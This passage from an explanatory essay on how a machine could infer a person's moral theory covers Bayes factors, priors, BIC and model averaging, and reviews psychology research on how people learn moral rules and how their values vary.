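In this example, there is also a limit to how strongly the evidence can favor aggregation. A fifth of the threshold theory's credence is on k = 2, which no question of this kind can distinguish from aggregation, so the threshold theory's marginal likelihood is always at least a fifth of aggregation's. The Bayes factor for aggregation therefore cannot exceed 5, and a learner who starts at even odds cannot reach a credence in aggregation above 0.83. Three yeses have already brought it to 0.80, so more yeses could add only about 0.03. Evidence for the threshold theory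 has no such limit. If the machine asks again at n = 3 and she again says "no", the odds in favor of the threshold theory rise almost ninefold, provided her errors are independent.

A designer can remove the ceiling by deciding that a threshold of 2 doesn't count as a threshold and dropping it from the list. Three yeses then favour aggregation by 17 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. The person's answers are the same, so the increase comes entirely from how the designer defines "threshold".

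### How the prior on k changes the result

The next table keeps the first set of answers (yes at 100, yes at 20, no at 3) and even odds between the theories, and changes only the prior on k.

| Prior on k | Marginal likelihood of the threshold theory | Bayes factor for the threshold theory | Credence in the threshold theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over 2, 5, 10, 50 and never | 0.326 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
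| Half on never, the rest even | 0.207 | 2.6 | 0.72 |
| Even over ten values, adding 200, 500, 1,000, 10,000 and a million | 0.167 | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| 90% on never, the rest even | 0.049 | 0.6 | 0.38 |

The same answers favour the aggregation theory in the last row, where the designer thinks that nearly everyone with a prohibition on killing is an absolutist. The threshold theory then puts most of its probability on three noes, so the two yeses count heavily against it.

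The third row shows a less obvious danger, which is that adding very high thresholds lowers the average, because each one predicts three noes. A designer might include them to be open-minded, since somebody might really hold that only a million lives could justify a killing. If the designer kept adding them without limit, the Bayes factor would approach 9 to 1 for aggregation, even though k = 5 fits the answers nine times better than aggregation does.

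Continuous parameters behave in the same way, except that the effect has no limit. Oelrich and colleagues study linear regression, in which a model predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of other quantities, and use a standard prior whose width depends on a number g. Under this prior, each weight in the model multiplies the marginal likelihood by 1 ÷ √(g + 1). An extra weight therefore has to improve the fit tenfold to offset this factor when g is 99, and a hundredfold when g is 9,999. A designer who picks a very large g to seem neutral about the weight has in practice decided against including it.

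By contrast, a learner that already accepts the threshold theory and only wants to estimate k doesn't need to choose its prior carefully. A couple of yes answers rule out values such as 200 or a million, so the estimate hardly depends on whether the prior included them. The comparison between theories remains sensitive to those values, so a designer should try several defensible priors on k and check whether the conclusion changes. In this example, the first three priors all favor the same theory, but by different amounts.

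### Starting odds and the division into theories

The prior over the theories themselves is easier to handle, because the prior odds simply multiply the Bayes factor. Someone who began with credence 0.1 in the threshold theory would end with 0.31 after the first set of answers, and someone who began with 0.9 would end with 0.97. If a report gives the Bayes factor, each of them can calculate their own posterior, but the result still depends on the prior on k that was used to calculate the factor.

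Dividing the theories differently changes both priors. Suppose she says "yes" to everything. If the two theories start at even odds, aggregation ends with a probability of 0.80. If the designer instead treats each value of k as a separate theory and gives all six hypotheses equal credence, aggregation ends at 0.45, the same as k = 2. Gustafsson and Torpman's strict test counts views that could never disagree as one theory. If the designer applies it to these questions alone, aggregation and k = 2 merge into one theory, which starts at 1/5 and ends at 0.81.

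Adding theories to the list changes the machine's predictions much less than its credences in the theories. When the designer goes from two theories to six, the credence in aggregation falls from 0.80 to 0.45, but the probability that she would say "yes" if asked again at n = 3 falls only from 87% to 82%. Most of the credence that aggregation lost went to k = 2, which predicts the same answer. A fairly arbitrary list is therefore acceptable if the machine only has to predict what she will say, but not if it has to tell her which theory she holds.

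### An approximation without a stated prior

Computing a marginal likelihood can be laborious when a theory has many parameters, and choosing priors for them invites argument. The Bayesian Information Criterion, which the statistician Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978, avoids both difficulties at the cost of some accuracy. It gives each theory a score:

BIC = −2 ln(L) + p ln(N)

L is the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values, p is the number of parameters and N is the number of observations. Lower scores are better, and half the difference between two scores approximates the logarithm of the Bayes factor. For the same L, each extra parameter divides a theory's estimated marginal likelihood by √N. The formula still implicitly assumes a prior, which holds about one observation's worth of information on each parameter.

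The approximation suits large samples and smoothly varying parameters. The running example has neither, and the formula is inaccurate for it. For the first set of answers, it gives a Bayes factor of 9 ÷ √3, or about 5.2, in favor of the threshold theory, instead of the exact 4.0. For three yeses, it gives √3, or about 1.7, in favor of aggregation, instead of the exact 4.0.

The Bayesian information criterion is more useful for a data set like that of the 2007 Norwegian fairness experiment, which has 190 decisions. Dropping the libertarian ideal from the model removed one parameter, the share of students who held that ideal, and made the data about half a million times less probable. The criterion divides that ratio by √190, or about 14, to penalize the extra parameter. The resulting odds are roughly 36,000 to 1 in favor of keeping the ideal, so including it improved the fit far more than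 an extra parameter alone would be expected to.

### Picking a theory or averaging over all of them

Once it has its posterior credences, a learner can select the most probable theory and work with that one, or it can keep all of them and average their predictions. Statisticians call the second course Bayesian model averaging:

P(next answer | data) = Σ P(next answer | theory, data) × P(theory | data)

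Suppose the person who said "no" at 3 and "yes" at 20 and 100 is now asked about n = 7. A learner that selects the threshold theory and then the best value of k finds a tie between 5 and 10. It predicts a "yes" with 90% probability if it picks 5, but only 10% if it picks 10. Selecting the threshold theory but averaging over k gives 50%, which fairly represents what that theory implies. Averaging over both theories gives 58%, because the aggregation theory still has credence 0.20 and predicts a "yes".

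The difference is larger if the machine repeats the question at n = 3. Under the selected threshold theory, the chance of a "yes" is 14%, while under the average it is 29%. If its credences were accurate, a machine that had selected the threshold theory would see the answer change about twice as often as it predicted.

Selecting one theory also has advantages. A single theory is easier to explain to the person and easier for her to correct, and when its posterior is 0.99, averaging gives practically the same result. At 0.80, the choice between selecting and averaging still matters, and whether 0.80 is enough to act on depends on the stakes, which Bayes factors don't measure. Posterior credences also don't show whether any theory on the list is right, since they can concentrate on one model when all of them are wrong, as Oelrich and colleagues point out.

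### Learning a rule from examples of wrongdoing

The machine in the running example treats its user's principles as given. Some psychologists and philosophers think the user may have acquired them by inference similar to the machine's. Most people judge that causing a harm is worse than allowing it. Some researchers trace such judgments to emotion, and others to an innate moral grammar like the one Noam Chomsky proposed for language. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue instead that a child could learn the distinction by ordinary statistical learning from a few ambiguous examples.

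Their argument borrows from research on how children learn words. In *Learning Moral Rules*, Lopez (2018), who worked on the 2016 paper, describes an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds heard a new word applied to one or three Dalmatians. Children who heard it applied to one extended it to dogs in general, but those who heard it applied to three extended it only to Dalmatians. Three Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if the word meant "dog".

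The coincidence can be measured. Fu (2023), in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, repeats an example in which someone rolls 1, 4, 1 and 2, and a friend tries to work out whether the die has four sides or eight. Each of those rolls has a probability of 1/4 with the smaller die and 1/8 with the larger one, so the four together are 16 times more probable with the smaller die. In general, if a hypothesis allows a certain number of equally likely examples, its size, then

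P(n examples | hypothesis) = (1 ÷ size)ⁿ

With each new example, the smallest hypothesis consistent with the examples becomes more probable relative to the others, which psychologists call the size principle. This is the same penalty on flexibility, since the eight-sided die spreads its probability over more outcomes.

Rules of conduct can be nested in the same way. Imagine a nursery where the rule is either "don't break toys" or "don't let toys get broken". The second, broader rule also forbids standing by while a toy falls off a table. Suppose that half of all scoldings under the broader rule would be for standing by. If a child sees three scoldings, all for breaking something, those scoldings are 2³ = 8 times more probable under the narrow rule. She can conclude that the rule concerns only what people do, even though nobody has told her that standing by is allowed.

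The strength of this evidence depends on where the examples come from. Lopez says the learner expects them to be random and representative. But adults may scold mainly for breaking things because that is easier to see than a failure to catch something. If 90% of scoldings would be for breaking things even under the broad rule, three scoldings for breaking things favour the narrow rule by only 1.4 to 1.

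A machine has the same problem when it learns from its user. If she volunteers three examples of wrongdoing and all are acts, the size principle applies, with the same caveat that some wrongs may come to mind more easily than others. The principle doesn't apply if the machine chooses the cases and she only labels them, because both rules forbid the acts and she is equally likely to call them wrong under either. To tell the rules apart, the machine would have to ask her about an omission.

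### Experiments on acts and omissions

A blog post on the paper *Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments in which participants saw examples of someone breaking an unfamiliar rule by doing something that caused an outcome. When they then judged new cases, they counted other actions that caused such outcomes as violations, but not failures to prevent the outcome. To teach participants that the rule covered omissions, the researchers had to include omissions among the examples.

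The size principle predicts this, but it cannot fully explain one result. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that in the earlier work a single violation was enough for participants to infer an act-based rule, meaning one that forbids intentionally producing an outcome but does not forbid allowing it. On the nursery assumptions, a single example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, so people seem to have expected an act-based rule before they saw any evidence.

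Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn this expectation because most of the rules they meet are act-based, though it might instead be innate. They call the expectation an overhypothesis, the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term for a generalisation about what other generalisations will be like. In Bayesian terms, experience with earlier rules supplies the prior for the next one.

If that is right, learning a few unusual rules should change what people expect of new ones, and three studies tested this. In the first, participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based rules, which forbade allowing an outcome. When they then had to work out a new rule, those who had learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think that it also forbade allowing an outcome. The second study found that learning three consequence-based rules had a greater effect than learning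 one. In the third, participants read examples of either act-based laws or strict-liability laws, which also cover accidents. Those who read the strict-liability laws were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

A simple count shows how the second study's result could arise. Say a learner's experience amounts to four act-based rules and one consequence-based rule, and she expects the next rule to follow the proportions so far, so she gives an 80% chance that it will be act-based. One more consequence-based rule lowers this to four in six, or 67%, and three more lower it to four in eight, or 50%. A single example of a forbidden act that is twice as likely under an act-based rule as under a consequence-based one would then raise her estimate to 89% if she began at 80%, but only to 67% if she began at 50%.

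But adults have met far more than five rules. If participants had been counting every rule they had ever met, three more should have made almost no difference. They may have treated the experiment's rules as a separate system with its own patterns, as a traveller might treat the rules of a foreign country. The studies therefore give good evidence that expectations about rules can change, but weaker evidence that the everyday expectation formed this way.

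In *Rational rules*, Nichols (2021) extends the approach to other features of common morality, including the assumption that an act is permitted unless a rule forbids it. In *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, May (2023) accepts much of the account but points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. If rules against these wrongs are as common as May says, experience should lead learners to expect act-based rules less strongly than they would from "don't hit" and "don't steal" alone.

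Evidence about one rule may also transfer less well than evidence about a general policy. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* reports four experiments in which participants could learn from a series of 13 dilemmas whether following moral rules or weighing costs and benefits worked better. About half the participants in each experiment began by choosing the cost-benefit option, and participants then changed more systematically when cost-benefit reasoning succeeded than when rules did. A suggested reason is that there is one cost-benefit strategy but a vast number of rules, with a different rule relevant in each dilemma. A value learner faces the same asymmetry. Evidence that its user gives weight to the number of lives saved bears on every case involving lives, but the learner can infer little about her threshold for lying from evidence that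 she has one for killing, unless she sets her thresholds in a similar way.

### How closely people follow the formula

People generalised narrowly in the act and omission studies, but a learner that used no statistics might do the same by extending each example to whatever resembles it. A sharper test keeps the examples fixed and changes the size of the hypotheses. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) reports such a test on a different distinction, between rules that bind one group and rules that bind everybody.

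In one experiment, 480 adults saw an island with about 100 cartoon inhabitants called Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore some item, such as a ribbon. A video then picked out four wearers, all from one group, and labelled each as breaking a rule. Participants judged whether other wearers were breaking it too. The group that the four came from made up 20%, 50%, 80% or all of the population. If the rule bound everybody, picking four violators from the same group would be a striking coincidence when that group was a small minority, but not when it was a large majority.

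| Sampled group's share of the island | Bayes factor for the narrow rule | Predicted share applying the rule outside the group | Adults who did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 | Under 0.2% | 28% |
| 50% | 16 | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 | 29% | 48% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% | 70% |

The predictions assume that a learner initially considers the two rules equally likely. Adults moved in the predicted direction, which resemblance alone would not explain. But they applied the rule to outsiders far more often than the formula predicts, and Partington and colleagues conclude that people are biased towards inclusive rules, perhaps through their prior.

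No single prior fits these figures, though. A learner who began with 70% credence in the broad rule would match the last two rows almost exactly, but she should then apply the rule to outsiders only 13% of the time in the second row and 0.4% in the first. The adults did so 39% and 28% of the time. To reach 28% in the first row, she would have had to start more than 99% sure that the rule was broad. Carelessness explains some of the gap, since about one adult in ten failed to apply the rule even to another wearer from the sampled group. People may also differ in their priors, so the percentages may not describe any one learner. Even so, the adults seem to have responded to the statistics much more weakly than Bayes' rule requires.

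The researchers also tested 120 children aged five to eight, in the 20% and 80% conditions only. The seven- and eight-year-olds limited the rule to the sampled group in 33% of usable trials when the group was a minority and 18% when it was a majority. The five- and six-year-olds did so in 8% and 15%, with no sign of the expected pattern, though even they showed some sensitivity to group size when they put the rule into their own words. The younger children's choices are a problem for a theory of how children acquire moral distinctions, because children show a subtle understanding of rules as early as three.

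Researchers also dispute whether people follow the size principle in other kinds of rule learning. The psychologist Ansgar Endress argued in 2013 that learners do not prefer more specific hypotheses, and that researchers can fit Bayesian models to any pattern of data. Frank (2013) replied that the specific criticisms lacked support and that formal models remain a powerful way to describe thinking. Endress (2014), in *How are Bayesian models really used?*, answered that the results Frank cited for the size principle did not support it. Endress's complaint about fitting any data is partly justified here, because if a researcher may choose the prior after seeing the results, a preference for narrow rules and a preference for broad ones can both count as Bayesian. The island experiment is more informative than most because a model must use the same prior for all four conditions, and the simple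 model does not fit the results under that constraint.

Fu objects that rules about ribbons are not moral rules, and that people who learn rules about ribbons statistically may not learn moral rules that way. Fu also cites research suggesting that people treat evidence against beliefs central to their identity as a threat, and sometimes hold those beliefs more firmly afterwards. This is a serious problem for the idea that adults revise their morals as Bayesians, but less so for the claim that children first acquire them by statistical learning. Fu's conclusion that Bayesian learners would have no moral disagreements goes too far, because learners with different priors or evidence can disagree for a long time.

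None of these objections undermines the machine's own use of Bayes' rule. The machine needs the probability of a person's answers under each theory, and she can hold a theory without having reached it rationally. *Learning social rules* raises a point that concerns the machine more directly. Inferring a rule no broader than the examples makes sense for arbitrary rules, but people can also ask what a moral rule is for and widen it when the narrow version fails to serve that purpose. The post's example is a law that lets men but not women vote, since it is hard to find a purpose for voting rights that applies only to men. Someone brought up on "don't break toys" may decide, once she thinks about why toys matter, that she should have caught the one falling off the table. A machine that had inferred the narrow rule from her earlier judgments would then be wrong about what she now believes, even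 though it had described her upbringing correctly.

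## A short list of theories or a continuous range of values

The learner in the running example chooses between two theories, but a single number, d, could describe the same people. Here d is the penalty, in lives, that a person attaches to causing a death, so acting scores n − 1 − d. If d is below 1, the person's answers match the aggregation theory. If d is 8.5, the person switches to "yes" at n = 10, as the threshold theory predicts when k is 10. For an absolutist, d is infinite.

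A list of separate theories makes sense if people cluster on this scale, for example if many are near zero, many are at infinity and hardly anyone is in between. If people are spread smoothly along it, any line between the theories is arbitrary, and the learner would do better to estimate d directly. Most moral questions involve several such scales at once, such as how much a person cares about relatives, strangers and her own income. Researchers have built some models that assume clusters and others that assume a smooth spread.

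### Weights instead of theories

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, describe a learner that has no list of theories. What they call a moral theory is a set of weights on six principles, each of which gives a reason to care about somebody. The person may be oneself, a relative, a member of one's own group, someone with whom one exchanges favours, a member of a wider cooperative community, or simply a human being. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The weight on oneself sets the balance between one's own welfare and everybody else's, and the value that person i places on another person j is

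αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σ wₚ fₚ(i, j)

where wₚ is the weight on principle p, fₚ is 1 if the principle applies to the pair and 0 if it doesn't, and φᵢⱼ allows for personal feelings that no principle explains. Someone with weights of 0.5 on herself, 0.3 on relatives and 0.2 on people in general values her brother at 0.5 and a stranger at 0.2. A learner that has worked out these weights can predict how she will treat a cousin it has never seen her meet.

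The model is hierarchical, so the learner estimates each person's weights and her group's average weights at the same time. The learner assumes that individuals' weights follow a bell curve around the group average, so what it learns about one member helps it estimate the weights of the others. Suppose a group gives some consideration an average weight of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one member's few answers taken alone suggest a weight of 2, with a standard error of 1. The learner averages the two figures in proportion to their precision, which is one divided by the variance, and gets (4 × 1 + 1 × 2) ÷ 5 = 1.2. As the member answers more questions, her own answers count for more in this average.

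Kleiman-Weiner and his co-authors tested the model only in simulations, with 20 artificial agents in two groups. The learner saw mostly its own relatives and group. It inferred their weights quickly but remained unsure about outsiders. The agents chose by the same formula that the learner used to interpret them, so the simulations could not show whether people have weights of this kind.

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied the approach to real answers from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Each session has 13 scenarios built from 20 kinds of character, which the researchers reduced to 18 abstract features such as being old, female or a doctor. The model gives each respondent a weight for every feature and also learns which weights are correlated.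 For example, someone who gives a high weight to infants may well give a high weight to pregnant women too.

The researchers fitted the model to each respondent's first eight judgments and predicted the other five. Its predictions improved as they raised the number of respondents from 4 to 128, even though each person contributed only eight judgments. A version that treated each respondent separately did not improve, because it could not use one person's judgments to predict another's. They also found that 1,727 American respondents took longer over scenarios where the model's predicted probability of swerving was near 50%, which suggests that people find these cases hard because the considerations nearly balance.

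Continuous weights evidently work fairly well on such dilemmas, but every model in the test used them, so a model with a few types might have predicted the judgments just as well. The bell curve could also mislead a learner if types exist. If half a country gave the young a very high weight and the other half gave them none, the model would predict that each new respondent holds a moderate view, which nobody holds.

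### How people picture one another

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) directly compares continuous weights with discrete types, using a simpler kind of choice. In a binary dictator game, one player chooses between two fixed allocations, such as 4 points for herself and 1 for the other player, or 3 for herself and 5 for the other. The other player has no say. Because the total can differ between the options, generosity and a dislike of inequality can lead to different choices, which they cannot do when a player divides a fixed sum.

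In the first experiment, 83 people watched four computer-controlled characters make choices like these and predicted each one's next choice. The researchers gave each character a fixed weight on its own payoff and another on the other player's. The pairs of weights were (1, 1) for a utilitarian character, (1, 0) for a selfish one, (1, −1) for a competitive one and (−1, 0) for one that tried to lose.

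Stanley and his co-authors compared two kinds of model of what the participants had in mind as they made their predictions. The continuous model spreads an observer's credence over a 21 × 21 grid of possible weights and updates it by Bayes' rule after each choice. A typological model updates in the same way but allows only a few points on the grid. They started with familiar typologies, then tried all 2,300 sets of three types and all 12,650 sets of four that a 5 × 5 grid allows, along with a sample of larger sets. They scored each model by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the participants' predictions, so a lower loss is better.

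| Model of the observer | Loss |
|---|---|
| Continuous weights | 5,811 |
| Best set of types, adjusted to each participant | about 8,470 |
| Continuous weights, but no learning from what the characters do | 10,684 |
| Two types, good and evil | 14,640 |
| Three types: altruistic, selfish and competitive | 16,905 |
| The four true types, in their true proportions | 17,381 |

With 160 predictions from each participant, a model that always assigned a probability of 50% would have a loss of about 9,200. The continuous model assigned the participants' actual predictions a geometric mean probability of about 65%. The best set of types assigned them about 53%, only slightly better than chance. The ready-made typologies did worse than chance because they often assigned high probabilities to predictions the participants did not make. The continuous model did about as well on a 5 × 5 grid, so its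 finer grid does not explain the difference.

This is strong evidence about how people picture others, but it is almost no evidence about whether values themselves are continuous. The four characters belonged to four distinct types. The model given this information from the start had the highest loss, because the participants didn't have it. People may place others on a continuous scale whether or not those others' values are continuous.

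The comparison has other limits, most of which the researchers point out. It covers only two weights and only types at evenly spaced points. Participants saw each character choose many times, and simple types might be more useful to an observer who has less information. Above all, the choices concerned payoffs for two players, and the researchers did not ask participants about killing, promises or any ethical theory.

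In the second experiment, 73 students played with one another, alternately choosing and predicting. A computer drew every payoff at random from the whole numbers 1 to 5, which allows 5⁴ = 625 different games. The researchers then looked for the formula that best described the students' choices and predictions. By switching 17 features on or off, they generated 526 candidates and ranked them with the Bayesian information criterion. The winner has seven parameters:

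U(A) = V₁(own gain)^γ₁ + V₂(other's gain)^γ₂ − α(amount behind)^γ₃ − β(amount ahead)^γ₃

The gains compare option A with the alternative, and the last two terms compare the two players within option A. V₁ measures self-interest, V₂ measures altruism, α measures the dislike of being behind, and β measures the dislike of being ahead. The exponents let a large difference count for more or less than in proportion to its size.

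Six standard formulas from economics and psychology ranked between 255th and 454th. A designer who drew a short list from the best-known formulas would have missed hundreds of better ones. But a flexible formula is harder to fit to one person. When the researchers simulated people with known parameters, each making 60 choices, the estimates of self-interest and altruism correlated with the true values at 0.83 and 0.86, but the estimates of two of the exponents correlated at only 0.39 and 0.37. Errors this large also make it hard to tell whether people fall into a few types, because imprecise estimates of a few true types look much like a continuous spread.

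### Three classes of Dutch commuter

*Computer Says I Don't Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021) starts from the opposite assumption, that a few classes can capture most of the moral variety in a society. It uses a survey in which 99 Dutch car commuters supported or opposed each of 16 transport policies, giving 1,584 choices. The policies cover every combination of raising or lowering car tax by €300 a year, travel time by 20 minutes per working day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by 5 a year.

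In their model, everyone in a class has the same weights. The researchers estimated the weights and size of each class together, without knowing in advance who belonged to which class, and chose to use three classes. In the table, a more negative number means a stronger dislike of an increase.

| Class | Share | Tax | Travel time | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financially driven | 14% | −2.56 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.56 |
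| "Want-it-all's" | 65% | −0.97 | −0.33 | −1.92 | −1.41 |
| Efficient | 22% | −1.02 | −1.72 | −0.75 | −0.36 |

For the first class, only the weight on tax was statistically distinguishable from zero. The third class gave 20 minutes of travel more weight than 100 serious injuries and 5 deaths combined. A single set of weights fitted to all 99 commuters would hide these differences in the trade-offs people accept.

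The evidence for exactly three classes is weaker. The Bayesian information criterion was 1,369.5 for three classes and 1,361.0 for four, which corresponds to odds of about 70 to 1 in favour of four. Martinho and her co-authors kept three because they found four too many to interpret and because the fourth improved the fit by less than 4%. They argue that beyond a handful of classes, the improvement in fit is too small to justify the extra parameters. But the criterion was still improving at four, the largest number they tested, so it might have favoured an even longer list.

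A continuous spread of weights could also produce this pattern. Height varies continuously, yet three heights describe a population better than one, and with enough data ten will do better than three. To find out whether the commuters fall into classes, the researchers would have had to compare their model with one in which weights vary continuously.

Martinho and her co-authors rightly decline to match the classes to named ethical theories, since wanting a lower car tax is not an ethical theory. Their formula also adds up consequences, so it could not have represented a commuter who thinks it wrong to trade deaths for travel time at any exchange rate. The classes therefore give little support to a short list of *normative theories*, even if a short list of preference profiles is useful.

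The researchers then compared two imaginary AI systems that choose policies for society. One uses a single set of weights for everybody. The other, which they call morally uncertain, scores each policy for every class and averages the scores, weighted by class share. The systems disagreed on 85 of 5,000 random pairs of policies (1.7%), and the policies in those pairs were nearly tied.

They disagreed so seldom because each class's score is a weighted sum of the same four consequences, and so is the average of the three scores. The average's weight on tax, for example, is 0.14 × 2.56 + 0.65 × 0.97 + 0.22 × 1.02, or about 1.2. The morally uncertain system therefore chooses exactly as a single imaginary commuter with average weights would. The class distinctions would matter far more if a machine served one commuter, because the three classes rank the 16 policies quite differently. The correlations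 between their rankings are only 0.45 to 0.53, where 1 means perfect agreement.

### Doing without theories

Some philosophers doubt that moral uncertainty has to be about theories. Jennifer Rose Carr's *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020) proposes that a decision-maker should divide her credence directly among hypotheses about how valuable her options are, then choose the option with the highest expected value. In the running example, she would have credences about the value of causing one death to save five people, or ten, or a hundred, without asking which theory implies those values.

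The proposal is meant to avoid a problem of units. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, imagines a man who can't decide whether he may eat fish because he is torn between the moral theories of W. D. Ross and Peter Singer. To weigh the two possible mistakes, he needs to compare how bad eating fish is on one theory with how good it is on the other, but neither theory provides a way to convert between the two.

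Aboodi objects that removing the theories does not provide a common unit either. Suppose the man finds a numerical function endorsed by Singer and another endorsed by Ross. He can divide his credence between the two functions without thinking about theories, but he still has no reason to believe a unit in one equals a unit in the other.

Aboodi thinks Carr's method can work when the doubt comes from a person's own conflicting intuitions. For example, a woman deciding whether to eat fish for lunch feels that animal suffering hardly matters compared with human concerns, but suspects that this feeling is a prejudice. If the feeling is right, she rates eating the fish at +1 and avoiding it at −1. If it is wrong, she rates eating it at −6 and avoiding it at −1, using the same unit. She gives the two possibilities equal credence, so eating the fish has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding it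 has −1, and she avoids it. The comparison is legitimate because she made both sets of ratings on one scale, and calling them theories would not change that.

A value learner could use the same procedure with a user who is undecided between conflicting assumptions, by asking her to rate the options on one scale under each assumption. But a learner that gives up theories altogether can no longer use them to generalise from one case to another.

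Plain weights have a similar weakness, according to de Font-Reaulx. A utility function records how much someone values a thing but not why, and people value most things for the sake of something else. He proposes calculating the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is the value that o has in itself and each Impact term is the difference o makes, by the person's own beliefs, to the expected value of some other outcome x. Suppose a woman rates catching flu at −100 and staying well at 0, and believes that a vaccine will cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Vaccination is then worth 15 to her. A learner that recorded only the 15 would keep booking her vaccinations after she found out that this year's vaccine doesn't work. One that recorded the reason would lower the value to zero.

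This is a good argument for giving values some internal structure, but not for any particular list of theories. It derives most values from a few basic ones, and leaves open what those are and whether people fall into types according to their basic values. It also suits some moral views better than others. An absolutist's refusal to kill is not a means to something else she wants, so the learner would have to enter her prohibition as a basic value.

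### Types with variation inside them

A model can have both types and weights. The model in the Norwegian fairness experiment had three ideals and a continuous weight on fairness within each. Describing the students in the second dictator-game experiment also required a similar model. When Stanley and colleagues allowed two formulas instead of one, each with its own continuous parameters, the second formula fitted 37 of the 73 students better. It treats payoffs as gains or losses around the midpoint of 3, whereas the first compares the two options with each other.

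Predictive accuracy depended much less on the choice of formula than on its parameters. Using the best single formula for every student achieved 95% of the improvement over chance that came from using each student's own best formula, and using two formulas achieved 98%. Five rules for choosing the number of formulas yielded three, three, four, five and eight. Stanley and his co-authors conclude that no single number is correct and that the choice is a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy.

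A person may mix principles instead of belonging to one type. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) fitted utilitarian, deontological and hybrid models to 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions about which of two groups of pedestrians to save. The utilitarian model adds up a value for each character on a side. The deontological model does not depend on who the characters are, and penalises a side if saving it requires the car to swerve or if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. The hybrid model combines both kinds of term in one score, using 22 parameters.

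On small samples, these models predicted decisions better than a neural network with over 3,000 parameters, but the network overtook them as the data grew. The researchers used the network's predictions to find what the hybrid lacked, and closed much of the gap by adding principles about differences between the two groups, such as age and sex. The designers' short list of principles was enough for a small data set, but a large one revealed considerations they had not thought to include.

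Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest a similar extension of their model, in which an act's score falls by δ times the degree to which it breaks a rule, whatever its consequences. No finite δ can represent an absolutist, so absolutism belongs on the list as a separate hypothesis.

### One theory is right, or a blend is

A learner with a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories is unsure which one the person holds. This differs from estimating that she gives each theory half the weight in a blend. More answers from her should move the learner's credence in each theory towards 0 or 1 if she holds only one, but should bring its estimate closer to the weights she actually uses if she considers both. A blend can also be a theory in its own right. Ross, for example, held that there are several basic duties, which we have to weigh when they conflict.

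Suppose a learner believes that someone is either an aggregationist or an absolutist, with equal credence in each. It asks her whether she may cause one death to save 5 people, and then whether she may do so to save 500. She answers "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. With a 10% error rate, an aggregationist would give this pair of answers with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and an absolutist with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The learner's credences therefore stay at 0.5 each, and they would still be 0.5 if it asked the same two questions ten more times and got the same answers.

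Yet she has made her view fairly clear. If she counts causing a death as 20 extra deaths, the same pair of answers has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the learner had included this blend as a third hypothesis and started with a credence of one third in each, its credence in the blend would now be 0.82. In practice, the learner would not know the figure of 20 in advance and would have to spread its credence over many possible values, so the blend would gain less credence.

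Data pooled from many people can hide this distinction. If half a population were aggregationists and half absolutists, about half would say "yes" at 5 and about half at 500. A model with one set of weights for everybody could only describe each person as nearly undecided in every case. Agrawal and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all their respondents, so their hybrid model may describe people who each balance outcomes against rules, or a mixture of people who attend mainly to one or the other. A learner needs several answers from the same person to tell these two possibilities apart.

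She may also alternate, judging by outcomes on some occasions and by rules on others. Suppose she is equally likely to answer as an aggregationist or as an absolutist each time. If the learner asked her the question about 5 or 500 people twice, she would contradict herself half the time, compared with 18% of the time if she followed one theory with a 10% error rate. The learner would miss this difference if it never repeated a question.

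## Choosing questions that tell the theories apart

Repeating a question can show that someone alternates between two theories, but no question can distinguish between theories that give the same verdict in every case. A designer therefore needs to know which theories on the list can give different verdicts, and in which cases.

### Theories that always agree

James Dreier, Jennie Louise and Douglas Portmore have suggested that consequentialism can be made to agree with every other moral theory, or nearly every one, about which acts are right. Consequentialism is the family of theories, including utilitarianism, on which an act is right if no available alternative would have a better outcome. Critics object that a consequentialist would have to approve of convicting an innocent man to prevent a riot. A consequentialist can answer by counting the wrongful conviction as a very bad part of the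 outcome. On their view, the same move works for whatever a rival theory condemns, and if the theory forbids an act absolutely, the consequentialist can count the act as so bad that nothing else outweighs it. If these philosophers are right, a learner whose list includes consequentialism in this broad sense can never find evidence against it.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, tries to make the move as easy as possible and finds that it still fails for some theories. He counts a theory as consequentialist if it permits exactly the best available outcomes according to a single ranking of all possible outcomes. He proves that a theory's verdicts fit this definition if and only if they meet three conditions:

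- Everyone who faces the same choice of outcomes gets the same verdict.
- At least one option is always permissible.
- If x is right and y is wrong in one situation, y is wrong in every situation where x is available.

Familiar theories break each of these conditions. One such theory forbids everyone to violate rights, even to prevent more violations by others. If Ann and Bob each face a choice between an outcome in which only Ann violates a right and one in which only Bob does, the theory requires each to choose the outcome in which the other commits the violation. A theory with several absolute prohibitions may leave no permissible option when they conflict.

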